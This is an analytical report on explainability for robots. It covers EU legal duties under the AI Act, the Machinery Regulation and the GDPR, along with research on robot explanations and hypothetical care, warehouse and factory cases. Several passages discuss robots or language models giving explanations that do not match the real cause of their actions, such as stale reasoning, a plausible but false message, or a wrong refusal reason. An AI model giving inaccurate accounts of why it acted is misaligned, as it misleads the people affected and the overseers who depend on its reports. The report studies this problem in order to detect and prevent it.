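*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a robot's movement depends on its reasoning. The experimenters make the robot act after only some of its reasoning steps and compare that movement with the one it makes after all of them. If the robot moves its hand 10 cm to the left in both cases, the remaining steps made no difference. Movement generally depended less on reasoning in a version that reasoned and moved at the same time, probably because the reasoning lagged behind the movement. Such a robot could display a reason that applied a moment earlier but no longer does.

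Training can improve faithfulness. Gammelli and Pavone built a program that scores whether each reasoning step fits what the robot observes and follows from the previous step, and they used the scores as a reward in training. The trained model responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to rare, altered driving scenes. This gives some support to the idea that robots cope better with new conditions when they act for the reasons they state, although the scenes were synthetic and the score measures faithfulness only indirectly.

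The premise that available explanations supply evidence about reasons is therefore not always true. It can be true of a particular robot if somebody has tested its explanations or if they come directly from the software that makes the decisions. A manufacturer that uses a language model could restrict it to translating a logged cause into plain words, and then check the translations. Without such a check, a fluent explanation adds little to the evidence from performance and may make people overconfident.

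### A robot arm in a cage

A hypothetical factory arm picks metal parts from a tray and places them on a conveyor belt. An opaque neural network finds the parts in a camera image. The arm works inside a locked cage, and a separate switch cuts its power whenever the gate opens. The arm has made 30,000 picks under fixed lighting without dropping anything.

Nobody needs to know why the network recognises a part. The contract is narrow, the tests closely match the conditions of use, and a mistake damages a part rather than a person. The arm doesn't make decisions about anyone, so nobody has a decision to contest. The factory's trust in the arm can be warranted by the arm's record and by tests of the gate switch. This case is a counterexample to the premise that trust always needs evidence about reasons.

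An explanation could still be useful. If the arm starts missing parts after the factory changes supplier, an engineer would want to know whether the network had relied on the old parts' shine. But she could also retest the arm with the new parts and retrain the network. Robbins accepts that explanations can be useful in this way but denies that they should be compulsory.

The verdict depends on the cage around the arm. If the factory removes the cage so that people can work beside the arm, the network may have to tell a hand from a metal part, and the 30,000 picks are no evidence that it can. The factory would need new tests with gloves, sleeves and tools, and knowing what the network relies on would help the factory choose those tests.

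### A care robot that refuses a request

A resident of a care home asks a robot to bring her painkillers, and it refuses. It may have refused because the records show that she took a dose an hour ago, or because it misheard her, mistook her for another resident, or classified her as confused because of her accent. The refusal looks the same in each case, but only the first reason is acceptable.

Suppose tests show that 98 of every 100 refusals are correct. The manager may reasonably conclude that the robot is good at its job. The resident wants to know whether it was wrong to refuse her, which the percentage doesn't show. If she learns that the robot refused because of a recorded dose, she can reply that she dropped the tablet and never took it. She also depends on an institution that she can't easily leave, so her case comes close to those for which Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation.

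A nurse could read the robot's log and explain the decision to the resident. The care home could also follow the insurer's example by letting the robot carry out straightforward requests and pass every doubtful one to a nurse, who decides and gives her own reasons. The robot's network could then stay opaque. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the medical debate, similarly finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. The arrangement fails at night if no nurse is free, because a resident who waits four hours in pain has in effect been refused.

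If the robot gives a reason for refusing, a false one could be worse than giving none. A resident who is told "You have already had your dose" may doubt her own memory and stop asking. Before relying on such messages, the care home should test the robot with a record that shows no recent dose, keeping everything else the same. If the robot still refuses and gives the same reason, the message is false. If it refuses and gives a different reason, the staff have found a second rule that they need to know about.

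## What European law requires of robots and their makers

Three EU laws turn parts of the ethical requirement into legal duties, whereas the expert group's 2019 guidelines are not binding. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 sets safety requirements for machines, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 gives people rights over their personal data. As of December 2026, however, several of the provisions that matter most for explanation don't apply yet.

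### When a robot counts as high-risk

The AI Act's main transparency duties apply to high-risk systems. A robot's software can be high-risk because of its use or its role in a product's safety.

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and evaluating workers. It would cover a robot that rated warehouse staff, but not one that only carried boxes.

The product route, in Article 6(1), applies when the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. AI counts if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, but not if it serves only convenience or efficiency. A warehouse robot's person detector is therefore a safety component, while its route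 planner normally isn't, unless a bad route could send the robot down a staircase.

Outside assessment is compulsory for six categories of machinery, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Two of them cover safety functions that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Machinery Regulation doesn't define this phrase. On a narrow reading, it covers only machines that keep learning after they are sold. This fits a recital describing machinery that "can learn to perform new actions". On a broad reading, it covers any behaviour that a machine acquired through training. Only the broad reading covers the many robots that use a neural network the manufacturer trained and then froze.

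IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations asked for a delay of at least 24 months, partly because nobody had settled what the categories meant. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected that outside assessment was crucial for machines whose safety depends on AI. By March 2026 the associations had dropped the request without giving a reason.

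The effect of a high-risk classification depends on whether the product is in Section A or Section B of the Act's Annex I. Medical devices are in Section A, where the full high-risk requirements apply, so the maker of a surgical robot with an AI safety component will have to comply with Articles 13 and 14. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Articles 13 and 14 will not directly cover a warehouse robot's person detector. The European Commission has to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead.

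### Who owes what under the AI Act

Article 13 requires a provider, the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, to make the system's operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use the system. The provider must also give them clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, the known circumstances in which it could be dangerous, and how to oversee it and interpret its logs. If Article 13 applied to the hospital delivery robot, the maker would have to warn the hospital about glare, but a patient could not demand the warning because the duty is owed to deployers.

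Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties make oversight possible, but the evacuation experiment suggests that people may still follow a faulty robot.

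Article 4 covers staff training and also applies to AI systems that aren't high-risk. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to support AI literacy. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, so a warehouse manager could attend a course and still not know when the robots fail.

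Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. This requirement gives legal force to part of the 2011 Principles of Robotics, which asked that a robot's machine nature be transparent. A wheeled robot with a synthetic voice may need no announcement, but a reception robot with a natural voice might, since visitors could think that an employee was speaking through it. The article does not require the provider to explain anything either robot does.

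Article 86 entitles a person affected by certain decisions to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system from the list of sensitive uses, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A worker could use this right if a robot's reports on her speed led to her dismissal, but not to learn why the robot had blocked her path.

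### Whether Article 13 requires explainable models

The wording of Article 13 leaves room for dispute over how much a provider must do about an opaque model. On a demanding reading, the provider must choose a model that people can understand or add tools that explain its individual outputs. The argument for this reading is that the article covers how a provider designs a system, and a manual doesn't change the design. A recital of the Act also refers to the 2019 guidelines and links transparency with "appropriate traceability and explainability", although recitals don't create duties by themselves.

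On the more modest reading, adequate documentation is enough. The Act requires the instructions to describe a system's technical ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which implies that some lawful systems have no such ability. The Act also doesn't ban opaque models.

The modest reading is more convincing about the choice of model, but documentation can't satisfy Article 13 in every case. Suppose a surgical robot pauses whenever its network is less than 80% confident that it has identified a blood vessel. If the manual explains this, a surgeon can interpret the pause and take over without knowing how the network works. Suppose instead that the robot displays a "risk score" of 7, and nobody can tell whether the risk comes from bleeding, a worn instrument or a dirty lens. A longer manual on the training data wouldn't help the surgeon use that score appropriately, so the provider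 would have to change what the robot displays.

Article 13 won't take effect until December 2027 at the earliest, so no court has been able to apply it to a provider. Technical standards may settle much of what it requires before then, since providers who follow the official standards are presumed to comply.

### How the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable

The Omnibus came about partly because standards were delayed and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules. The EU adopted the amendments on 8 July 2026, and they entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of those rules would have started to apply.

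| Provision | Start date | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, information about automated decisions | 25 May 2018 | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Formally, but with little to apply to |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for the listed sensitive uses | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 | No |
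| Machinery Regulation, safety requirements | 20 January 2027 | No |
| Machinery Regulation, additional requirements for high-risk AI | By 2 August 2028 | No |

The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the postponement doesn't cover the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI. The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86 either. But that article depends on the high-risk classification rules, which start in December 2027, so it probably has little practical effect before then.

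A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A surgical robot first sold in July 2028 could therefore remain outside Articles 13 and 14 for years. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

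The Commission must add machinery requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and incident reporting. Until separate standards exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

Unions see this as a loss of protection. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the ETUC, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe an imaginary forklift whose AI fails to detect a colleague. The emergency brake doesn't engage, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault. They warn that machinery will lack equivalent AI safeguards until the Commission acts, possibly as late as August 2028, and that the new rules may be weaker. By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk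 systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and allowed more time.

The gap that worries the unions is only partly due to the move to Section B. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for all products to August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then anyway. The move adds to the gap only if the Commission is late or writes weaker requirements.

A better reason for concern is that the Commission doesn't have to transfer Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, to the Machinery Regulation. That article requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, appoint competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation mainly places duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors, so it has no obvious place for these employer duties.

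### What a machine must communicate and record

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), comes closer than the AI Act to requiring robots to explain their actions. Section 1.1.6 of Annex III covers machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why".

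The requirement that a machine communicate its plans to operators is one of several ergonomic principles for reducing their discomfort, fatigue and stress. An operator is someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. The Regulation puts a visitor in the machine's path in a separate category, "exposed person", and doesn't require the machine to communicate its plans to her.

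The requirement also concerns planned actions. If it applied to the hospital robot, the robot might have to tell the nurse operating it, "Turning back because I can't see the floor". It wouldn't have to explain itself if she later found it at the pharmacy and asked what had happened. The text doesn't expressly require the stated reason to be the actual cause, so a manufacturer might try to defend a plausible but false message like "Corridor too busy".

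Section 1.2.1 requires the control system of a self-evolving machine to allow the recording of data on the "safety related decision-making process" of its software-based safety systems. This data must remain available for one year after collection, but only to show a competent national authority, following a reasoned request, that the machine meets the safety requirements. A separate log of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. This requirement also applies to machines that don't learn.

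The one-year record resembles the ethical black box, but the Machinery Regulation doesn't list what the record must contain. A manufacturer could record only that the robot detected "no person" at 10.42 and continued at full speed. The regulation's phrase "decision-making process" suggests that the final output alone is not enough, but a standard or a court will probably have to specify how much more the manufacturer must record.

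Autonomous mobile machines must also have a supervisory function where relevant. It must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and alert her to dangerous situations that require her intervention. She can stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and it must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive. These rules apply to a machine whether or not its behaviour is self-evolving. They help the supervisor recognise danger, but they don't entitle her to an explanation of the machine's behaviour.

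The Regulation excludes robots and other machines designed for police or military purposes. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under certain electrical or radio equipment rules. This exemption would normally cover a robot vacuum cleaner at home but not a robot cleaning a hospital.

According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the amendments up to July 2026 left the start date of 20 January 2027 unchanged. The older Machinery Directive applies until then. Machines placed on the market under the directive before that date can still be sold afterwards, so a new robot in a warehouse may have neither the recorder nor the announcements.

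### The right to information about automated decisions

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. These are mainly decisions covered by Article 22, which rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to Mondaq, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this category broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract.

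In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the EU explained what information people can demand about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract after Dun & Bradstreet assessed her credit automatically. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

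The company therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data. A complex formula is not enough, though it may be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the information contains a trade secret, it must submit the information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. In the hospital example, publishing code that the nurse can't read would not meet this requirement, and neither would giving a justification that played no part in the decision.

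This right seldom applies to a robot's movements. A delivery robot steering round a visitor may process her image, but it doesn't make a decision about her with legal or similarly significant effects. A collision could affect her very seriously, but the robot would normally have treated her as an obstacle without using her personal data to assess her. The right is more likely to apply to the care robot that refused a resident's painkillers, because it used her medical record to decide whether she could have them and the refusal could affect her significantly. If no nurse took part in the decision, she could reasonably ask for an explanation under the GDPR.

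The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so the existing right remained in place.

### A warehouse robot injures a worker

Suppose a warehouse buys a robot that carries shelves. The manufacturer places it on the market in February 2027, after the Machinery Regulation has started to apply. The robot detects people with a neural network that keeps learning from images in the warehouse, so the network is self-evolving on either reading. In June, while a worker who doesn't operate the robot is kneeling to pick up a box, it runs into her and breaks her ankle.

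| Who is asking | AI Act | Machinery Regulation | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | No right to an explanation of the collision | No right to the safety records | A copy of her personal data, such as stored images of her |
| Employer | No Article 13 information about the detector | Instructions, warnings about remaining risks and information for the robot's supervisor | No right of its own; it must answer the worker's request for data it controls |
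| Investigator from the competent national authority | No high-risk documentation duty in force for the detector | Technical documentation, recorded safety decisions and, where necessary, source code | No special right to the robot's reasons |

The worker has the weakest claim to an explanation of the accident. Article 86 doesn't help her because the detector is not on the list of sensitive uses and the employer made no decision about her based on its output. If the robot or the employer stored identifiable images of her, she can request a copy under the GDPR, subject to the rights of anyone else in the picture. The images might show that she was in plain view, but not why the detector missed her. She can report the accident to the authorities, and national law on workplace safety or liability may give her other ways to obtain the records.

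The employer can demand clear instructions from the manufacturer. These should warn of any risk that remains despite the robot's protective measures, so if the manufacturer knew that the detector was poor at detecting kneeling people, it should have said so. But the Machinery Regulation doesn't entitle the employer to the source code or the recorded decisions. A careful employer would put access to an accident log in the purchase contract, and ask for this log to be separate from the official one, which exists only for checks by authorities.

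An investigator from the competent authority who gives reasons for her request can obtain the technical documentation and, if she needs it to check compliance, the source code or programming logic. She can also request the recorded safety decisions, but should do so before June 2028, when the manufacturer's duty to keep the data from the accident ends.

The records could help her find out whether learning had made the detector worse. The Regulation prohibits changes to a machine's settings or rules during learning if they could create a hazard. If the detector recognised kneeling workers in February but not in June, she could compare the recorded decisions from both months, look up the software versions, and test the detector with someone kneeling in the same place. The Regulation gives an investigator working for an insurer or a union no right to the same records.

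The worker's position is different if her employer uses software to rank staff by speed. Suppose she returns to work in 2028, still limping, and the software gives her a low score. Her manager relies heavily on the score and cuts her hours. This use of software is on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, so the employer must have told her about it beforehand, unless the system is an older one exempt under the transitional rules. Under Article 86, she can ask what part the score played and what the main elements of the decision were. If the GDPR's conditions are met, she can also find out how the software used her data, and argue that it treated her injury as poor performance.

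If the robot had injured her in December 2026, the investigator could still have requested the manufacturer's technical file under the older Machinery Directive. But that directive didn't require the robot to record its safety decisions, so there might have been no evidence of what the detector had registered.

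## Which parts of the requirement robotics research has taken up

From 20 January 2027, EU law will require manufacturers to ensure that some robots communicate their planned actions, and the reasons for them, to operators. Roboticists have worked on such explanations for more than a decade, mostly for the people who use robots. They have done much less work on explanations for bystanders, accident investigators, or people who want to challenge a robot's actions.

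### Four reviews of the research

Literature reviews give the best evidence of what the field has done, though each covers a different part of it. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviews 62 papers from 2008 to 2018 about robots and software agents that explain their behaviour, selected from 303 found in three publishers' libraries and Google Scholar. About half the applications were robot navigation or tasks that people and robots do together, while others included games and film recommendations.

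Schött and colleagues (2023), in *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction*, looked for ways to make a robot understandable to someone beside it. They found 1,126 results in the ACM and IEEE libraries, added 12 papers cited in other relevant work, and kept 71. Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024), in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, looked for methods a robot could use to produce explanations. They searched five databases and narrowed 803 results to 22 papers.

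Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) reviewed research on explainable self-driving vehicles in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. They found 169 papers from 2018 to 2023 on Google Scholar and kept 135. They chose a looser method than a systematic review so that they could include preprints and technical reports.

| Review | Papers | Testing | Real robots | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
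| Anjomshoae and colleagues | 62 | 59% had a user study, 32% had no evaluation | No count | Nearly always human users |
| Schött and colleagues | 71 | 24 measured understanding, 20 had no user study | No count | People near the robot |
| Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues | 22 | 11 proposed a way to evaluate explanations | 4 | No count |
| Tekkesinoglu and colleagues | 135 | No count | No count | Specified in 67 papers |

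Some papers appear in more than one review, so the figures can't be added together. None of the samples extends beyond 2023.

### Who receives the explanations

Only 16% of the papers that Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed adapted explanations to the person receiving them, for example by taking age into account. The reviewers also recorded why researchers wanted explanations, and a paper could have several motives. Transparency was a motive in 28 papers, trust in 22, collaboration in 16, communicating the robot's intentions in 12, control in 8, education in 4 and debugging in 3. The list doesn't include accountability or helping people contest a decision.

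Of the 67 vehicle research papers that stated an audience, 47 were about drivers, passengers or both, 16 were about pedestrians and four were about other vehicles. The other 68 papers in the sample didn't state one, but Tekkesinoglu and colleagues judged that they were mainly for technical readers.

Pedestrians also receive less information than people inside the vehicle. The reviewers sorted this information using Chen and colleagues' three levels of agent transparency, which cover an agent's current goals, its reasons, and the outcomes it expects. For people outside, they found work on showing that a car was driving itself or was about to stop, but they marked reasons and expected outcomes as "not addressed". A pedestrian might therefore learn that a car is stopping, but not that it is stopping for a cyclist she can't see and may soon move off.

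Research on explanations after a dangerous event is also scarce. The review lists only ten papers, eight of them technical. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues nevertheless write that current techniques can be used to explain what happened, how and why, including which breach of duty led to an accident. This claim is too strong because, although a log can help reconstruct a collision, whether somebody breached a duty depends on what the law required of them.

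### How researchers test the explanations

Many researchers never find out whether their explanations work. Only a third of the papers reviewed by Schött and colleagues measured understanding, and most of those asked people whether they felt they understood the robot instead of testing whether they did. The TOROS questionnaire also relies on people's judgment of their own understanding. The reviewers cite an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people understood a robot less when it explained itself, so researchers can't assume that an explanation helps.

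Half of the 22 papers on generating explanations that Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues reviewed included no way to evaluate the explanations. The proportion in the field is probably higher, because the reviewers scored each paper on ten quality questions, including whether it had a method for evaluating its explanations, and dropped those with low scores.

Of the same 22 papers, 18 used only simulated robots, three used real ones and one used both. The reviewers suggest that the pandemic and limits on space and hardware may have encouraged simulation. A simulation includes only the conditions that programmers build into it, such as sun on a polished corridor floor, so it is poorly suited to discovering causes that nobody expected. The other reviews give no comparable count, so it isn't clear whether this small sample is typical.

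There is also little evidence about which explanations suit which people. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review of 59 articles, found little research on how different types of explanation affect drivers.

### Whether researchers use governance frameworks

None of the four reviews counts how many papers cite a law, standard or set of ethical guidelines, so the effect of these documents on the research is hard to judge. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues use the IEEE transparency standard to distinguish information that people receive before using a vehicle from answers they get while using it. Anjomshoae and colleagues suggest that the GDPR may have contributed to the increase in papers from two in 2009 to 18 in 2018. But 33 of the papers they reviewed came from the US, more than from all of Europe, so European law is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

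Transparency is at least a common topic, according to a review for the construction industry. *Trustworthy AI and Robotics and the Implications for the AEC Industry* (Emaminejad and Akhavian, 2021), which cites the EU expert group, examined 484 papers on trust in AI and robotics or on AI in construction. It classified 143 under transparency and interpretability and 82 under reliability and safety, but these figures include AI systems that have nothing to do with robots.

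### An architecture with several explainers

A robot usually runs many programs, and the person asking a question doesn't know which one is responsible. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, gave each part of a robot its own explainer and added a selector that chooses between them. It works as follows:

1. The explainers collect logs and other data from the robot's existing software, which doesn't have to change.
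2. When somebody asks a question, the selector checks the robot's most recent plan.
3. If a step failed or the plan was invalid, the selector chooses the explainer for that part. If nothing failed, a language model chooses the explainer that best fits the question.
4. The selector sends the chosen explainer the question, the task, the result of each step and the period in which the task took place.
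5. The explainer answers in ordinary language.

The researchers used a wheeled home-assistance robot called TIAGo. Its five explainers work in different ways:

| Part of the robot | How HEXAR explains it |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model receives the request, the plan, any errors and the result of each step |
| Navigation | A language model reads the navigation logs, guided by examples of possible problems |
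| Asking a person for help | A causal model identifies what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed |
| Speech | A fixed message reports the only fault it covers, running out of time |
| Pizza recommender | LIME identifies the ingredient that most influenced the recommendation |

Roboticists have begun to treat causality as a basic part of making robots credible and safe, according to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of causal explanation. A robot with a causal model can also explain what it didn't do, or which observation it wrongly ignored.

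Love and colleagues tested HEXAR in a studio flat in 20 situations. They put obstacles in the robot's way, plugged it into its charger, changed its settings and inserted faulty plans. In one situation, a person refused to help it. They gave the robot three versions of each task and asked three questions about each version, which produced 180 explanations.

HEXAR was compared with two alternatives that had the same information. In one, a single language model read all the logs. In the other, every explainer answered and a language model combined the answers.

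| Result | HEXAR | One language model | All explainers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation gave the real cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Explanation contained a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Real cause and no false statement | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.73 seconds | 7.86 seconds | 10.05 seconds |

The version that combined all the answers usually found the real cause but often added a false one. When the robot couldn't bring a cup of coffee because it was charging, both HEXAR and the combined version gave that reason, but the combined version also listed a missing trip to the kitchen as a mistake in the plan. Someone who believed this might have tried to correct a plan that was fine.

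HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer 179 times out of 180. In the other case, the planner had left out a trip to the living room, and someone asked why the robot hadn't gone there. The selector chose the navigation explainer, which reported that it didn't have enough information, an unhelpful answer but much better than an invented obstacle.

The researchers had caused the faults themselves, so they could check each explanation against its real cause. A satisfaction questionnaire can't do this.

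But 93% is probably higher than HEXAR would achieve in ordinary use. The researchers chose the faults and built the explainers, some of which already covered those faults. The speech explainer, for example, can report only one fault, and that was the only speech fault in the test. Three of the paper's authors judged the explanations. They didn't know which system had produced each one and almost always agreed, but the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary user would understand the explanations.

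HEXAR also depends on what the robot records. If the hospital robot's software didn't log the brightness of the camera image, no explainer could identify glare with any confidence. Love and colleagues therefore support continuous logging. They cite the ethical black box proposed by Winfield and Jirotka, so at least one engineering project has drawn on an idea from robot ethics.

### Looking inside vision-language-action models

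HEXAR suits robots with separate programs for planning, navigation and speech. A vision-language-action model may replace most of those programs with a single network, which leaves no planning rule to look up. If the model writes out its reasoning, that text may not reflect how it chose its actions, so researchers have begun to study the internal activity of these models.

Häon and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared patterns of activity inside a vision-language-action model with the patterns it uses to represent words. They found some that corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction. When they strengthened or weakened these patterns while the model was running, without retraining it, its actions changed. This is better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the patterns influence what the robot does.

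*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines where the error lies when a robot misunderstands an instruction. It uses probes, simple programs that try to recover a piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the link between an instruction and the scene more than 99% of the time, so the researchers concluded that the error arose later, in the part of the model that produces movement.

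A robot could therefore identify the red cup correctly and still reach for the blue one. If it generated its explanation from the earlier activity, it would tell its user, "I am picking up the red cup". This would accurately describe how the network had understood the instruction but not what the arm was doing, so finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the network used it to act.

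Researchers can test whether a model's internal activity caused its behavior by copying that activity from one run into another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses this method to study how two recent models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, process changes in the wording of an instruction. The researchers knew of no earlier systematic study, although people already control robots with such models. They also describe work by Grant and colleagues on five models, which found that averaging the activity across a model's input destroyed information the model needed for its actions. The averaged version still looked accurate by a standard measure, so a summary of a network could convince an engineer even if it left out the information that made the robot move.

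These methods have practical limits too. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) adapts a model using a method that requires access to the model's weights, which many companies keep secret. The researchers tested the method on only one type of robot arm. Many studies use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity down into features that people may be able to name. Each autoencoder produces its own set of features for its own model, so an auditor who understood one robot's features couldn't simply look for the same ones in another.

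Most of this work aims to give engineers better control. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) cites at least seven papers on the inner workings of these models. Five of their titles mention steering, control or fine-tuning, and none mentions explanations for users. The methods could eventually help a manufacturer check a robot's messages, but for now a nurse would gain more from a readable planning rule.

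### What robotics has done on each requirement

The table compares the main demands of the governance frameworks with the research. The assessments in the last column are this report's own.

| Requirement | What researchers have done | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that a machine is a machine | Tested displays that show when a car is driving itself | Some for cars, too little evidence for other robots |
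| Traceability | Developed ways to replay a robot's actions and to explain them from logs | Partial |
| Explanations for users | Developed many methods, mostly using text | Strong, but testing is often weak |
| Information for bystanders | Studied movement, lights and displays that show what a robot will do next | Good for intentions, little on reasons |
| Means to contest a decision | No category in any of the four reviews | Apparently very little |
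| Evidence for auditors | Produced technical explanations of models and some tests against known causes | Too little evidence to judge |

The evidence on disclosure is uneven because cars have attracted much more attention than other robots. Mercedes-Benz has permits to use turquoise exterior lights that show when its cars are driving themselves. None of the reviews counts studies of how a delivery robot should identify itself or tell passers-by that its cameras are recording, though the reviewers' search terms may have missed such studies.

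A technical explanation isn't necessarily useful evidence for auditors. Many of the vehicle papers use heat maps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model. A certifier might find such a map helpful, but would also need to know how often it was right and which conditions the tests covered. The reviews don't report any experiments in which certifiers or accident investigators used explanations to do their work.

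The entry on contesting decisions relies partly on an absence of evidence, and the reviewers may have classified a relevant paper under transparency or control. Related work looks at correcting a robot. In one study, passengers wanted to tell their car that a pedestrian wasn't going to cross, so that it could drive on. This would help someone with access to the controls, but a patient who wants to complain about late medicine doesn't have that access.

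### Whether robotics has neglected explainability

Schött and colleagues call transparency an afterthought in robot design because researchers usually add explanations to a finished robot. In 31 of the 71 papers they reviewed, the explanation came from outside the robot, for example from a separate screen or, in one study, from an experimenter.

Roboticists could reply that they meet many of the same needs without explanations. They design emergency stops, cages and warning lights, and they plan legible movements, which show where a robot is going. The reviews miss some of this work. Anjomshoae and colleagues, for example, deliberately excluded robots that people can understand without an explicit explanation, such as those that follow the plan people expect. A low count of explanations could therefore mean that engineers have made some of them unnecessary.

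This reply is convincing for someone in the robot's path, who has no time to read a sentence. Interface designers have also considered what a robot should communicate. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that a self-driving car shouldn't tell a pedestrian to "Cross", because a vehicle in the next lane might not stop. The International Organization for Standardization recommends messages like "Stopping", which describe only what the car intends to do. In another study, pedestrians who saw a car's intentions projected onto the road also wanted to know when it would start moving again.

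Safety engineering can remove the need for some explanations, as it did for the factory arm in a cage, but it can't do so for harms that don't come from a collision. The hospital robot was physically safe when it turned back with the insulin. Its brakes and sensors may have met every standard, but the patient still didn't get her medicine on time and didn't know why.

Legible movement has a similar limit because it helps only people who are watching. Once the robot is back at the pharmacy, an investigator can't learn the cause of the delay from how it moved. She needs a record, and the patient needs somebody to explain it. The reply therefore fails for most questions that people ask afterwards. It also doesn't excuse weak testing by researchers who do provide explanations.

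Roboticists can't meet all of these needs by themselves. A patient can contest what happened only if someone at the hospital will hear her complaint and can put things right. But that person can do little if the robot recorded nothing, or recorded a false reason. Robotics research can fairly be criticised for neglecting people who need answers after the event, but not for neglecting explainability in general.

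### A proposal to bring governance requirements into robotics

Farooq and Iqbal (2025), in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, argue that transparency should be a basic principle of robot design. They divide it into four kinds, which would apply to the hospital robot as follows:

- Algorithmic transparency would let experts inspect the planning rules and the floor detector.
- Functional transparency would tell the hospital what the robot is for and that glare can make it turn back.
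- Operational transparency would show how the robot was making its decision at the time.
- Ethical transparency would disclose the values in its design, such as whether it treats insulin as more urgent than blankets.

The last kind is a useful addition because most explanations cover why a robot followed a rule, and few reveal that its designers never considered whether some deliveries matter more than others.

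Farooq and Iqbal recommend interpretable models for critical ethical decisions where possible, and methods such as LIME and SHAP to explain complex networks. They also want designers to consider transparency from the start and to involve users and policy makers. They recognise that robots have to act quickly and combine information from several sensors. They also accept that the right to an explanation has limits, which depend on how much a decision affects people, how urgent and complex it is, whether explaining it would threaten privacy or security, and whether an understandable explanation is possible.

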